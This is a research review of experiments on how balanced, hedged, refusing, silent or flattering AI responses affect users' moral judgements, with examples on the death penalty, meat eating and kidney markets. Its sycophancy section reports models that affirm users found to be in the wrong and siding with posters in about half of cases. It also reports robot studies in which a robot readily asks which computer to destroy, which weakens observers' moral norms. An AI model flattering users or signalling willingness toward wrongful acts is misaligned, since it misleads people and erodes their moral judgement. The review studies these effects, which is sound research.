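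Even if the effects cancel out on average, individuals may still change their views. If balance helps people match their answers to their principles, as in Sniderman and Theriault's experiments, then a libertarian and a law-and-order conservative might move in opposite directions after reading the same answer about an extremist rally. Each would end up with an opinion that fits their principles better. It would be odd to call this normalisation or a failure to correct, though a critic who thinks one of them holds the wrong principles would still object.

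In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. An AI that gives both sides in one answer avoids this. If it instead argues for a practice in one answer and against it two weeks later, because the user asked different questions, it would be balanced overall but could still leave the user leaning towards the later argument.

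### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

A famous experiment led psychologists to expect that evidence on both sides would make people's views more extreme instead of cancelling out. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups judged the study that agreed with them to be the better one. By the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

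If balanced AI answers had this effect, they could normalise a widely accepted practice. Suppose 90 people in 100 accept eating pork and 10 object to it, and a balanced answer moves everyone two points further in the direction they already lean. Average acceptance would rise by 1.6 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2), even though the answer favoured neither side and the objectors became more opposed. The tacit-endorsement argument doesn't rely on this mechanism, but the mechanism would produce the predicted result.

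The polarisation finding has not held up well in later research. The students had estimated how much their own views changed, which people judge poorly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also gave people mixed evidence about the death penalty. They found some polarisation when people reported how much they had changed, but not when the researchers compared ratings made before and after the reading. Readers may well feel surer of their view after criticising the study that contradicts it, without holding a more extreme view.

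The original experiment also had no group that read nothing. Guess and Coppock added one in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), which randomly assigned people to read evidence for the death penalty, evidence against it, some of each, or neither. They ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. On average, both supporters and opponents shifted toward the side supported by the evidence they read, and their views did not move further apart. If both groups respond to each piece of evidence in roughly the same way, reading one piece on each side should leave both about where they started.

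Researchers studying factual corrections have come to the same conclusion. Wise and colleagues write that studies looking for corrections that backfire have consistently failed to find them, although correcting a false belief differs from offering someone two arguable positions. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), however, Taber and Lodge gave people arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue tended to become more extreme in their views. So polarisation may occur among committed people even if it isn't the usual response.

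It is still unclear whether a balanced AI polarises its users. Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread of opinion rose only slightly after ordinary AI conversations, but nobody had told those models to be balanced. Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether the effects differed by party for the models that leaned or argued one way, but not for the balanced chatbot. The balanced chatbot's odds ratio of 1.03 shows little average change, but it could hide polarisation. If a balanced chat moved 5 in every 100 Republicans to the conservative side and 5 in every 100 Democrats to the liberal side, a sample with equal numbers of each would show no average change, while the gap between the parties would grow by ten percentage points. The researchers recorded everyone's party, so they could compare that gap with and without the chat.

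Neither experiment with a balanced chatbot covered abortion, assisted dying or the death penalty. The death-penalty studies are therefore the closest evidence on how balanced information affects people's views of a practice that some consider gravely wrong. They give little sign that it makes either side more extreme. But their participants read fixed summaries of research on a factual question, whether executions deter murder. Chatbot users can ask about whatever troubles them, and much of a balanced answer about the death penalty would address the moral question of whether the state should execute anyone.

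## When the AI presents both sides: effects on what users think others believe

The largest experiment on balanced chatbots detected no average shift in people's own opinions, but a balanced answer could still change what users think other people believe. Research on news reports shows that giving two sides equal space can make experts seem more divided than they are. None of the experiments reviewed here measured perceived moral norms after a balanced AI answer, so the evidence in this section comes from studies of films, economics, vaccines, climate change and court rulings.

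### How equal space could change a norm

Suppose 80% of ethicists think factory farming of pigs is wrong, and a user's estimate of that share is roughly correct. The user asks an AI about the issue and gets one paragraph for each side. Perhaps without noticing, the user takes the equal space to mean that the camps are similar in size, and now guesses that only 60% of ethicists object. The perceived norm has moved towards acceptance. Later, the user's attitude may change, so that they feel less uneasy about pork. Or only their conduct may change, so that they feel as uneasy as before but keep quiet when friends order it.

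The effect on attitudes could be small even if every step works. If the answer lowers the user's estimate of how many people oppose a practice by 20 points, and each 10-point drop raises the user's own rating of its acceptability by 1 point on a 100-point scale, that rating rises by only 2 points, too little for most of the experiments on attitudes to detect.

### Critics, economists and exact counts

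False balance means giving opposing views equal space when the evidence or expert opinion overwhelmingly favours one of them. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether it distorts people's perception of expert consensus even when they are shown exactly how many experts took each side.

In the first three experiments, about 800 Americans estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and had mixed opinions of the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, and they knew how Koehler had chosen the excerpts. These participants distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film than those who saw only the counts (d = 0.29,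 0.35 and 0.59). The effect was largest in the experiment that ensured people read each excerpt by having them rate it.

The effect was small when measured in points. In the first experiment, people who saw only the counts rated the good films 35.4 points out of 100 higher than the mediocre ones, and the gap was 34.3 points for people who also read the excerpts. In the third, the gap was 35.1 points without excerpts and 30.5 with them. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Koehler excluded anyone whose ratings barely separated the two kinds of film, and the excerpts were supposed to reduce that separation.

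People in the third experiment also rated how much the critics agreed in general. Those who had read the opposed excerpts gave ratings more than one standard deviation lower, but they had just read ten pairs of the most conflicting reviews available and may have been rating those pairs rather than the critics' agreement in general.

The fourth experiment more closely resembles a public controversy. Each of 393 people saw one statement about economics and the percentages of economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

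| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

About half of the participants also read one economist's comment from each side. The comments made the panel seem to agree considerably less on the first two statements but made little difference on the other two. People who read the comments also distinguished less between the two kinds of issue when they judged whether the panel agreed enough to guide government policy. This pattern was less clear, and not statistically significant, when participants predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree.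 The comments may have changed people's general impression of agreement more than their estimates of how many economists agreed.

Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not allow enough for how someone chose the comments they read, they may picture two camps and lean towards assuming an even split, or the conflict may leave them unsure about the whole subject. Any of these could happen with a balanced AI answer, which often doesn't say how many people take each side. The two-sided answers that Stray and colleagues tested closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, so readers hardly had to infer that opinion was divided.

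### Stating the weight of evidence

False balance can also affect people's own beliefs, at least about facts. In Dixon and Clarke's (2013) *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, 327 people read a news article that gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, claims on one side only, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. Other early results were mixed. Koehler cites one experiment in which a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect, and another in which conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on a second.

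The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a summary of where most experts stand. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested such a statement in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when paired with the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no such drop, and some of their ratings rose. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes the researchers' view that these statements let journalists include fringe voices without making a consensus look controversial.

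This result is compatible with Koehler's finding that even an exact count didn't cancel the effect of opposing comments. Suppose a contrarian lowers a reader's estimate of expert agreement from 80% to 70%, and a weight-of-evidence statement raises it by 15 points. The reader ends at 85%, above where they started but below the 95% they would have reached with the statement alone. Imundo and Rapp showed that the statement can offset the contrarian's effect. In Koehler's experiments everyone saw the count, and the opposing comments still reduced its effect.

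Giving the majority more voices may not work as well as warning people about false balance. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. They found no evidence that inviting five advocates of vaccination and one denier, instead of three of each, protected viewers' attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce the damage, at least among the highly educated people in the study. A sentence explaining that equal space doesn't mean equal support might therefore help an AI's users more than extra paragraphs for the majority. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure what viewers thought experts believed.

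### A chatbot with both sides of climate change

The closest study of a chatbot is *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026). Its chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change, four mainstream and four that opposed climate action or alleged a hidden agenda. It showed a short summary of any article the user clicked on. The researchers had prepared the articles in advance, so Infobot was much simpler than a chatbot that writes its own answers.

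Participants read at least four summaries and then rated Infobot. The first study compared 93 Americans who scored low on a scale of general conspiracy beliefs with 84 who scored high. The second compared 35 people who believed weakly in climate conspiracies with 23 who believed strongly. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Study | Weak conspiracy beliefs | Strong conspiracy beliefs |
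|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Infobot | First | 4.39 | 5.48 |
| Trust in Infobot | Second | 4.54 | 5.54 |
| Intention to use such a chatbot | First | 4.05 | 5.86 |
| Intention to use such a chatbot | Second | 4.91 | 6.09 |

People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more, although the researchers had predicted before the first study that they would trust it less. The researchers suggest this is because these people feel the mainstream media leave out their side.

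The paper recommends balanced news chatbots as a way to reduce polarisation. But Shreya Dubey, the lead researcher, warned in an interview reported by Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, that the feature that made Infobot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation" by giving fringe views the same weight as a scientific consensus.

The study tested neither the hope nor the worry. Participants rated their trust in Infobot, their intention to use it, their attitude towards it, and how easy, useful and risky they found it. The researchers also asked them, only once, whether humans had caused global warming, but had no comparison group without Infobot. They did not ask how far participants thought climate scientists agree.

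The high trust gives some reason to take the worry seriously, since people are more likely to draw conclusions from a source they trust. But the instructions said that such chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", so participants had little reason to infer anything from the even split. Koehler's participants also knew how the comments had been chosen, yet the comments still influenced them.

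### From other people's views to one's own

The last step, from a perceived norm to a personal attitude, is the least certain. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied this step around the time of the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. In an experiment before the ruling, they gave people a made-up expert opinion that a favourable ruling was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who read that it was likely thought same-sex marriage had more public support, and were more supportive themselves.

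The researchers then surveyed 1,063 other people five times before and after the real ruling. Perceived public support rose, but personal attitudes did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports the same pattern among liberals and conservatives.

The two results differ on attitudes. Random assignment was a strength of the experiment, but it compared a likely ruling with an unlikely one, so the difference could have arisen partly because the unfavourable forecast reduced support. The surveys followed a real event over five months, which makes them a better guide to lasting change. Tankard's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that other commitments, such as religious views, keep personal opinions from changing.

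Attitudes might still follow perceived norms over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. But legalisation also leads to same-sex weddings and married neighbours, which could also reduce bias, so a changed norm is only one possible cause.

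People's perceptions of what others believe don't always shift in the direction of an institution's decision, either. Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed Americans around the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion (*Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*). Among people surveyed repeatedly, estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points after the ruling. The researchers think extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling, including polls, helped cause the rise.

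They found no significant change in participants' estimates of how many Americans morally oppose abortion, or in participants' own moral opposition. People's beliefs about what others want the law to be can therefore change without a detectable change in their beliefs about what others think is wrong. The second kind of belief matters more for the claim that neutral answers make a practice seem morally acceptable.

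Studies of scientific consensus are also inconclusive. Rode et al. (2021) find good evidence that messages about the consensus on climate change raise perceived consensus, but mixed evidence that they change people's own beliefs or support for action. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* covers a reanalysis of two experiments in which misinformation lowered perceived consensus. The researchers linked that drop to less worry and less support for action. The misinformation included a fabricated petition by thousands of scientists, which is a much blunter message than an AI answer that gives each side a paragraph of equal length.

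Behaviour may change more readily than attitudes. Tankard points out that people sometimes go along with a group even when they are personally more hesitant. So a user who thinks hardly anyone else objects to a practice might stop objecting aloud, and others would then hear fewer objections.

### Moral questions are different

If giving both sides equal space pulls people's estimates of how many others accept a practice towards 50%, the practice will seem more accepted to readers who started below 50% and less accepted to those who started above it. For example, if a balanced answer moved estimates a quarter of the way towards 50%, an estimate of 10% would rise to 20%, and an estimate of 90% would fall to 80%.

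| Share the reader thought objected | Estimate after a balanced answer | The practice seems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Less accepted |
| 50% | 50% | Unchanged |
| 90% | 80% | More accepted |

A balanced answer about a practice that nearly everyone accepts, such as eating meat, would make objections seem more common, which is the opposite of normalisation. It would make the practice seem more accepted only if the reader had thought that most people objected. One answer could have both effects. If a reader thinks that 10% of the public and 70% of ethicists object to factory farming, moving each estimate a quarter of the way to 50% would raise the first to 20% and lower the second to 65%.

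False balance is also harder to identify on moral questions. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, so giving both sides equal space misrepresents their opinion. If ethicists were divided about equally over euthanasia, equal space would represent theirs correctly. Even where most ethicists agree, readers may not treat them as authorities on right and wrong as they do climate scientists on the climate, which would weaken the last step of the route. Strong opinions might also weaken the earlier steps, and Koehler largely avoided subjects on which participants were likely to have them.

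Weight-of-evidence statements could even have the wrong effect. Telling readers that most climate scientists agree helps correct a mistake about the evidence, but a statement that nine in ten people accept a practice, which may be just as accurate, also tells them that the practice is normal. An AI could report ethicists' views instead, but it would then have to decide whose opinion counts, and a developer that wants neutrality may not want it to make that choice.

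Researchers could test much of this by adding two questions to the experiments they already run. They could ask participants who got a balanced answer, an objection or no AI conversation to estimate what share of the public, and what share of ethicists, think the practice is wrong. Repeating the questions a few weeks later, and also asking participants for their own views, would show whether any change in the estimates lasts and whether participants' own views follow it.

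## When the AI raises no objection, hedges or declines to answer

Unlike a balanced answer, an AI's response may leave out the case against a practice when the AI helps with something wrong, avoids a verdict or declines to discuss the matter. Experiments suggest that people draw conclusions from such responses, but not always the same one. When a robot asked how to carry out a wrongful order, people who saw the exchange rated the act as more permissible. Observers tended to think that a person who declined to take sides in a political argument secretly disagreed with the audience.

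### Which computer should the robot destroy?

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) asked 47 Americans to imagine a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers, both important pieces of laboratory equipment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one.

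After reading this exchange, participants rated the act again, and the average rose from 2.38 to 3.83, even though the robot had not agreed to do anything. Their guesses about how permissible the robot would think the act was rose by about the same amount, from 3.13 to 4.62.

The researchers chose a clarifying question because real robots' language software asked for clarification as soon as it found an ambiguity, before checking whether the order was acceptable. A listener wouldn't know that. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) explains the listener's inference using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which people assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant and needed. If the robot were unwilling to destroy either computer, it would have no reason to ask "left or right?". The listener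 therefore infers that it is willing to destroy at least one. If the robot then refuses to destroy the left one, the listener may still think it would have destroyed the right one.

The first study had no comparison group, so the ratings might have risen because people answered the same question twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, added a comparison group. Of their 60 participants, 31 read the exchange about destroying a computer. The other 29 read one in which the human asked the robot to inspect a computer, and the robot asked which computer. Ratings of how permissible it would be to destroy a computer rose more in the first group. The Bayes factor was 107, meaning the data were 107 times as likely if the groups truly differed as if they didn't. Adjusting for the initial ratings gave a factor of about 32.

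The same two researchers then replaced the text with videos of a real robot, the child-sized humanoid Pepper (Jackson and Williams, *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, 2019). In the first video, Pepper mentioned that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of the computers, so participants knew the equipment mattered. In the second, a man or woman in the laboratory told Pepper either to knock over the computer or to inspect it, and Pepper asked which computer they meant. The analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group.

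Participants' own permissibility ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that heard the order to knock over the computer (1.03, with a 95% credible interval of 0.49 to 1.60). This is a large effect, but its size is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. Their guesses about the robot's view rose by almost as much.

### The order, the question and the refusal

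These results are the closest to direct evidence that an AI can make a wrongful act seem more acceptable just by not objecting. But the two groups in the video study heard different orders as well as different questions. Someone who watches a laboratory worker calmly tell a robot to knock over a computer may assume that the worker has a good reason, whatever the robot replies. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and also that hearing about the act repeatedly might have made it seem less bad.

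In their 2020 experiment, Pepper received the same order in both versions of a new video. A worker alone in the office decided he or she deserved a bonus and asked Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asked whether the worker meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it used a new method that checks each possible meaning of an order against a list of forbidden actions before replying. It said it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden.

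The 80 participants rated the theft as less permissible after the refusal than after the question. The evidence for this effect (a Bayes factor of 19) was weaker than in the video study of the computers. The evidence that the refusal changed people's beliefs about the robot's own view was far stronger (a Bayes factor of about 13,000). Participants also considered the refusal more appropriate and the robot that refused more intelligent.

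This rules out the order as the explanation, but normalisation is again hard to tell from lost correction. The question might have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal might have made it seem less acceptable. It is hard to tell which because nobody rated the theft before watching, and no group saw the order without a reply. Jackson and Williams conclude only that the refusal either reinforced the norm against stealing or avoided weakening it.

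It is also unclear what participants changed their minds about. Jackson and Williams suggest that participants may have inferred that damaging important equipment is permissible, that the computers weren't important, or that the robot's creator had a good reason to let it knock them over. Someone who decides that the computer must be broken hasn't changed their moral view of destroying property. In the text versions, participants knew that the robot had had ethical training, which gave them some reason to trust its apparent judgement. People sometimes follow an AI's recommendation even when it gives no reasons, so they may follow an implied one too.

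A chatbot can imply willingness in the same way. If a user asks for a pork recipe and the chatbot asks how many people are coming to dinner, it has clearly agreed to help. But the robot's question was informative because people had expected it to consider the act wrong. A user who never expected the chatbot to refuse learns little from its willingness. Jackson and Williams left open whether a voice assistant such as Siri would have the same effect, and their experiments with scripted robots are a poor guide to how people respond to a language model they use every day.

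### Approval is more than silence

An AI sends a much clearer signal when it tells users they did nothing wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its effects on people involved in personal conflicts. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that sided either with them or with the commenters. In a third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

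| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The differences are between people whose AI affirmed them and people whose AI did not. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label detectably affected these two outcomes. The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people had already formed a view of their own conflict.

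These figures don't show how an AI's silence affects users, because the comparison AI objected to what users had done. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for the live chats. The affirming model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.03-point gap therefore combines the effects of approval and objection, and approval might account for all of it or hardly any.

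*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an affirming AI with a neutral one. For the neutral AI, a model wrote a reply with no instructions about its stance, and a second step removed any validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, the researchers did not find that a single conversation with the affirming AI made users blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. If the two groups were equal in size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.17, so a large effect on blame is unlikely.

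They also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who used an AI talked to it 12 times, often about something they were doing or considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. People with the affirming AI felt more certain of their perspective than people with an AI that challenged them, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral AI.

One explanation is that objections change people's views while approval and neutrality don't, so users who hear no objection only miss a correction. Another is that users take neutrality as approval, so both make them equally sure of themselves. Comparing an affirming AI with a neutral one can't distinguish these explanations. The three-week study had a group without AI, but that group took only the first and last surveys, so it gives no baseline for how certain people felt after each conversation. The neutral AI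 was also supposed to present several perspectives, which makes it closer to a balanced presentation than to silence.

Other evidence on approval is mixed. In the feminism study, flattery from the model was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. In the live chats about conflicts, the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Some of its effect may therefore have come from what it left out, but nobody has tested this separately.

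Cheng and colleagues also measured how often models approve. They tested 11 models, all now old, on 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. For two other sets of messages, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, which left out replies that simply answered the question. They note that such a reply can imply approval, but their automated labels could not reliably separate implied approval from neutrality.

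Most of the replies had to be left out because they took no explicit position. The median model took one in 885 of 3,027 replies to general requests for advice (29%) and in 1,432 of 6,560 replies to statements that mentioned a potentially harmful action (22%). Some of the remaining replies were irrelevant to the action, but the models evidently gave no explicit judgment of users' conduct much more often than they praised or condemned it. If silence affects moral attitudes, even slightly, that effect has many more chances to occur than any effect of flattery.

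Users may not notice the difference between approval and neutrality. In the live chats, participants described the affirming AI as objective or fair about as often as the one that told them they were wrong. In the experiment that varied the label, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. This is only a correlation, and people who liked the advice may have called it objective for that reason. Still, a reputation for neutrality could make an AI's approval more persuasive.

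### When neutrality looks like disagreement

People who openly decline to give an opinion often seem to be hiding one. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments on this effect with 4,383 participants. In the first, 301 people read about a public figure who was asked a divisive question, such as a county judge asked whether abortion should be legal. The public figure replied that the issue was very complex and that they could not take a side at this time. Participants then guessed the public figure's real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative).

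The average guess was +1.11 when the audience was mostly liberal and −0.89 when it was mostly conservative. Observers therefore inferred opposite beliefs from the same words, in each case the ones the audience would dislike. Silver and Shaw reason that a judge who agreed with the audience would risk nothing by saying so, which leads observers to suspect that a judge who declines to take a side disagrees.

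If people interpret chatbots in the same way, a supporter of the death penalty who asks for a chatbot's opinion and gets none will suspect that it opposes executions, and an opponent will suspect that it favours them. The tacit-endorsement argument predicts that the supporter would instead take the lack of an opinion as approval.

But this suspicion depends on the speaker having a motive to hide something. In a later experiment, 499 people read about a judge who said he was neutral on gun control. When the judge was two weeks from an election, participants thought he leaned somewhat against their own side (0.45 on a scale from −3 to +3). When he was two weeks from retirement, they thought he was neutral (−0.05). A chatbot's developer has customers on both sides, and so has a commercial reason to offend neither. Users who think of that may be suspicious, though they have less reason to be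 if they know that the chatbot gives everyone the same answer.

Silver and Shaw measured what observers thought of the speaker, not whether observers changed their own views. An implied opinion may also have little influence if people distrust the person who seems to hold it. In one experiment, participants chose a partner for a game in which each player had to trust the other. About 61% chose someone who openly disagreed with them about gun control over someone who wouldn't take sides.

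In both the robot experiments and these ones, people were working out why someone would reply in that way, even though the results seem to conflict. The robot responded to an order with a question that made sense only if it was willing to obey. A judge who agreed with the audience could easily have said so when asked. A chatbot that gives a recipe without mentioning ethics offers fewer clues, because the user didn't ask for its opinion and most human cooks wouldn't have given one either.

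### Hedged answers and refusals

How a speaker explains their silence also affects what people infer from it. In another of Silver and Shaw's experiments, 548 people imagined a new acquaintance joining a group of friends who shared the participant's view on gun control. When gun control came up, the acquaintance either disagreed openly or declined to take sides in one of four ways.

| What the acquaintance said | Perceived disagreement (−3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 7) |
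|---|---|---|
| Would rather not take sides | 0.81 | 4.46 |
| The same, and tries not to talk politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| The same, and thinks both sides have good arguments | 0.27 | 4.97 |
| The same, and doesn't know enough to have an opinion | 0.23 | 5.04 |
| Openly disagreed | 1.52 | 5.29 |

The first two replies resemble a chatbot refusing to answer, either without giving a reason or by citing a general rule against discussing such subjects. Citing a rule barely reduced people's suspicion that the acquaintance was hiding disagreement. The third reply resembles a hedged answer, and it reduced that suspicion by two-thirds. People also rated the acquaintance who gave it as better informed than the one who openly disagreed. If users interpret a chatbot's replies as they would an acquaintance's, they will take a hedge as close to real neutrality and a refusal as mild disagreement.

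This casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that refusals endorse the status quo, at least as an account of how users interpret them. Supporters of the status quo would be the most likely to take a refusal as criticism.

The cash-box experiment measured moral judgements after a refusal, but that refusal came with a reason, that stealing is forbidden, which makes it an objection. A chatbot that says only that it can't discuss euthanasia gives the user no comparable reason to think euthanasia is wrong.

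An answer that hedges can still influence people. In the feminism study, the model that hedged more moved users towards its assigned position, though less far than the model that argued the opposite. Hedging may have weakened its influence, but the two models also made different arguments and engaged with users differently. To isolate the effect of hedging, a study would need to compare firmly and softly worded answers that make the same arguments and lean the same way.

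### Repetition without endorsement

An AI could also make wrongdoing seem more acceptable by mentioning it often. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people rated wrongs such as sharing fake news and business misconduct. They judged a wrong less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read the same description of it. Repeated descriptions provoked weaker negative feelings, which went with milder judgements. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion. The experiments gave only mixed support to the idea that repetition makes an act seem more normal.

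Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested this outside the laboratory. For 15 days, they sent news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to people's phones. On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated headlines they had and hadn't received, from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100 (extremely unethical). The repeated headlines averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. Judgements generally became milder the more often people had seen a headline, up to 16 times.

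A difference of about one and a half points is small, and people still strongly condemned the repeated wrongs. The average effect in the laboratory was 2.3 points out of 100. The permissibility ratings in the first robot study rose by almost a quarter of the scale, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the robot results, although the questions and scales were different.

The headlines described wrongs without approving of them, so this kind of normalisation doesn't depend on people taking silence as approval. A chatbot that condemned animal testing every day in the same words might dull users' reactions as much as a neutral one, because it would repeat the description just as often. A chatbot that recommended a cosmetic without mentioning how the company tested it would not have this effect, because users would never read about the animals.

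## Practices most people accept: meat eating and other cases

The worry that neutral AI will leave moral mistakes uncorrected is strongest for practices that most people accept today but that later generations may judge gravely wrong. Few experiments have tested AI conversation on such practices. In one, people became less committed to eating meat after a short chat with ChatGPT. In other experiments, chatbots argued for proposals that many people resist, such as a legal market in kidneys, and also shifted opinion. No published experiment seems to have compared a balanced answer with a critical one about the same accepted practice, which would directly measure how much correction is lost when AI stays neutral.

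### A conversation about meat

In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) asked 101 people about eating meat before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

Meat eaters commonly justify what they eat with four beliefs, that eating meat is "natural", "normal", "necessary" and "nice". According to *Selected Psychological Aspects of Meat Consumption*, Joy identified the first three and other researchers later added "nice". People who like animals but eat them may feel some discomfort, and a justification relieves it without a change of diet.

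The meaning of the result depends on ChatGPT's instructions, but neither the abstract nor that of an earlier version gives them or mentions a control group. The abstract describes the study as a test of how persuasive language models are, while Karakaş and Jaeger (2024) called the conversation "open-ended" in the earlier version. If ChatGPT was told to argue against meat, the study shows that an AI can weaken support for a practice most people accept by arguing against it. If it had no such instructions, the study shows that ordinary conversation about meat can make people less accepting of eating it, which is the opposite of normalisation.

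The before-and-after comparison can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of thinking about meat for a few minutes or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Regression to the mean is less of a concern than in the Hong Kong study, because noise doesn't lower a whole group's average unless the researchers chose participants for their high initial ratings.

The pattern of changes gives a little reason to think the conversation caused them. Whether people need meat to stay healthy is a factual question, so a chatbot can change someone's answer with information about nutrition. It can't easily change whether they like the taste of meat. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers might have lowered all four ratings, though they might also have felt silly denying that meat tastes good.

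### The unchanged belief that meat is normal

"Normal" can mean common or proper. If participants took it to mean common, there was no reason to expect their ratings to fall, because most people eat meat and an honest chatbot wouldn't deny it. They would have changed their own attitude to meat eating while still judging correctly how common it is. If they took it to mean proper, it is more surprising that their ratings didn't fall, since they had just come to doubt two of the usual reasons for thinking meat eating proper.

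Karakaş and Jaeger report no rise in the belief that meat is normal, but this is only weak evidence against normalisation. With 101 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Many participants may also have given high ratings at the start, leaving little room for a rise.

The result also isn't evidence that ChatGPT missed a chance to correct the belief that eating meat is normal, because nothing in the study shows that a more critical chatbot would have changed that belief. The belief wouldn't need correcting if it is just an accurate estimate of how many people eat meat.

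Changed beliefs may also make little difference to what people eat. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* reports a meta-analysis of randomised trials that measured consumption itself, at least a day after the treatment began. Its title indicates that the researchers don't think anyone has found a reliable way to reduce consumption by much.

### Kidney markets, up to eighteen weeks later

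The longest follow-up comes from Sheen's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. Sheen tested whether a chatbot could make Americans more favourable to legal kidney sales. The thesis cites surveys in which about 80% of economists but only 44% of the public supported the idea.

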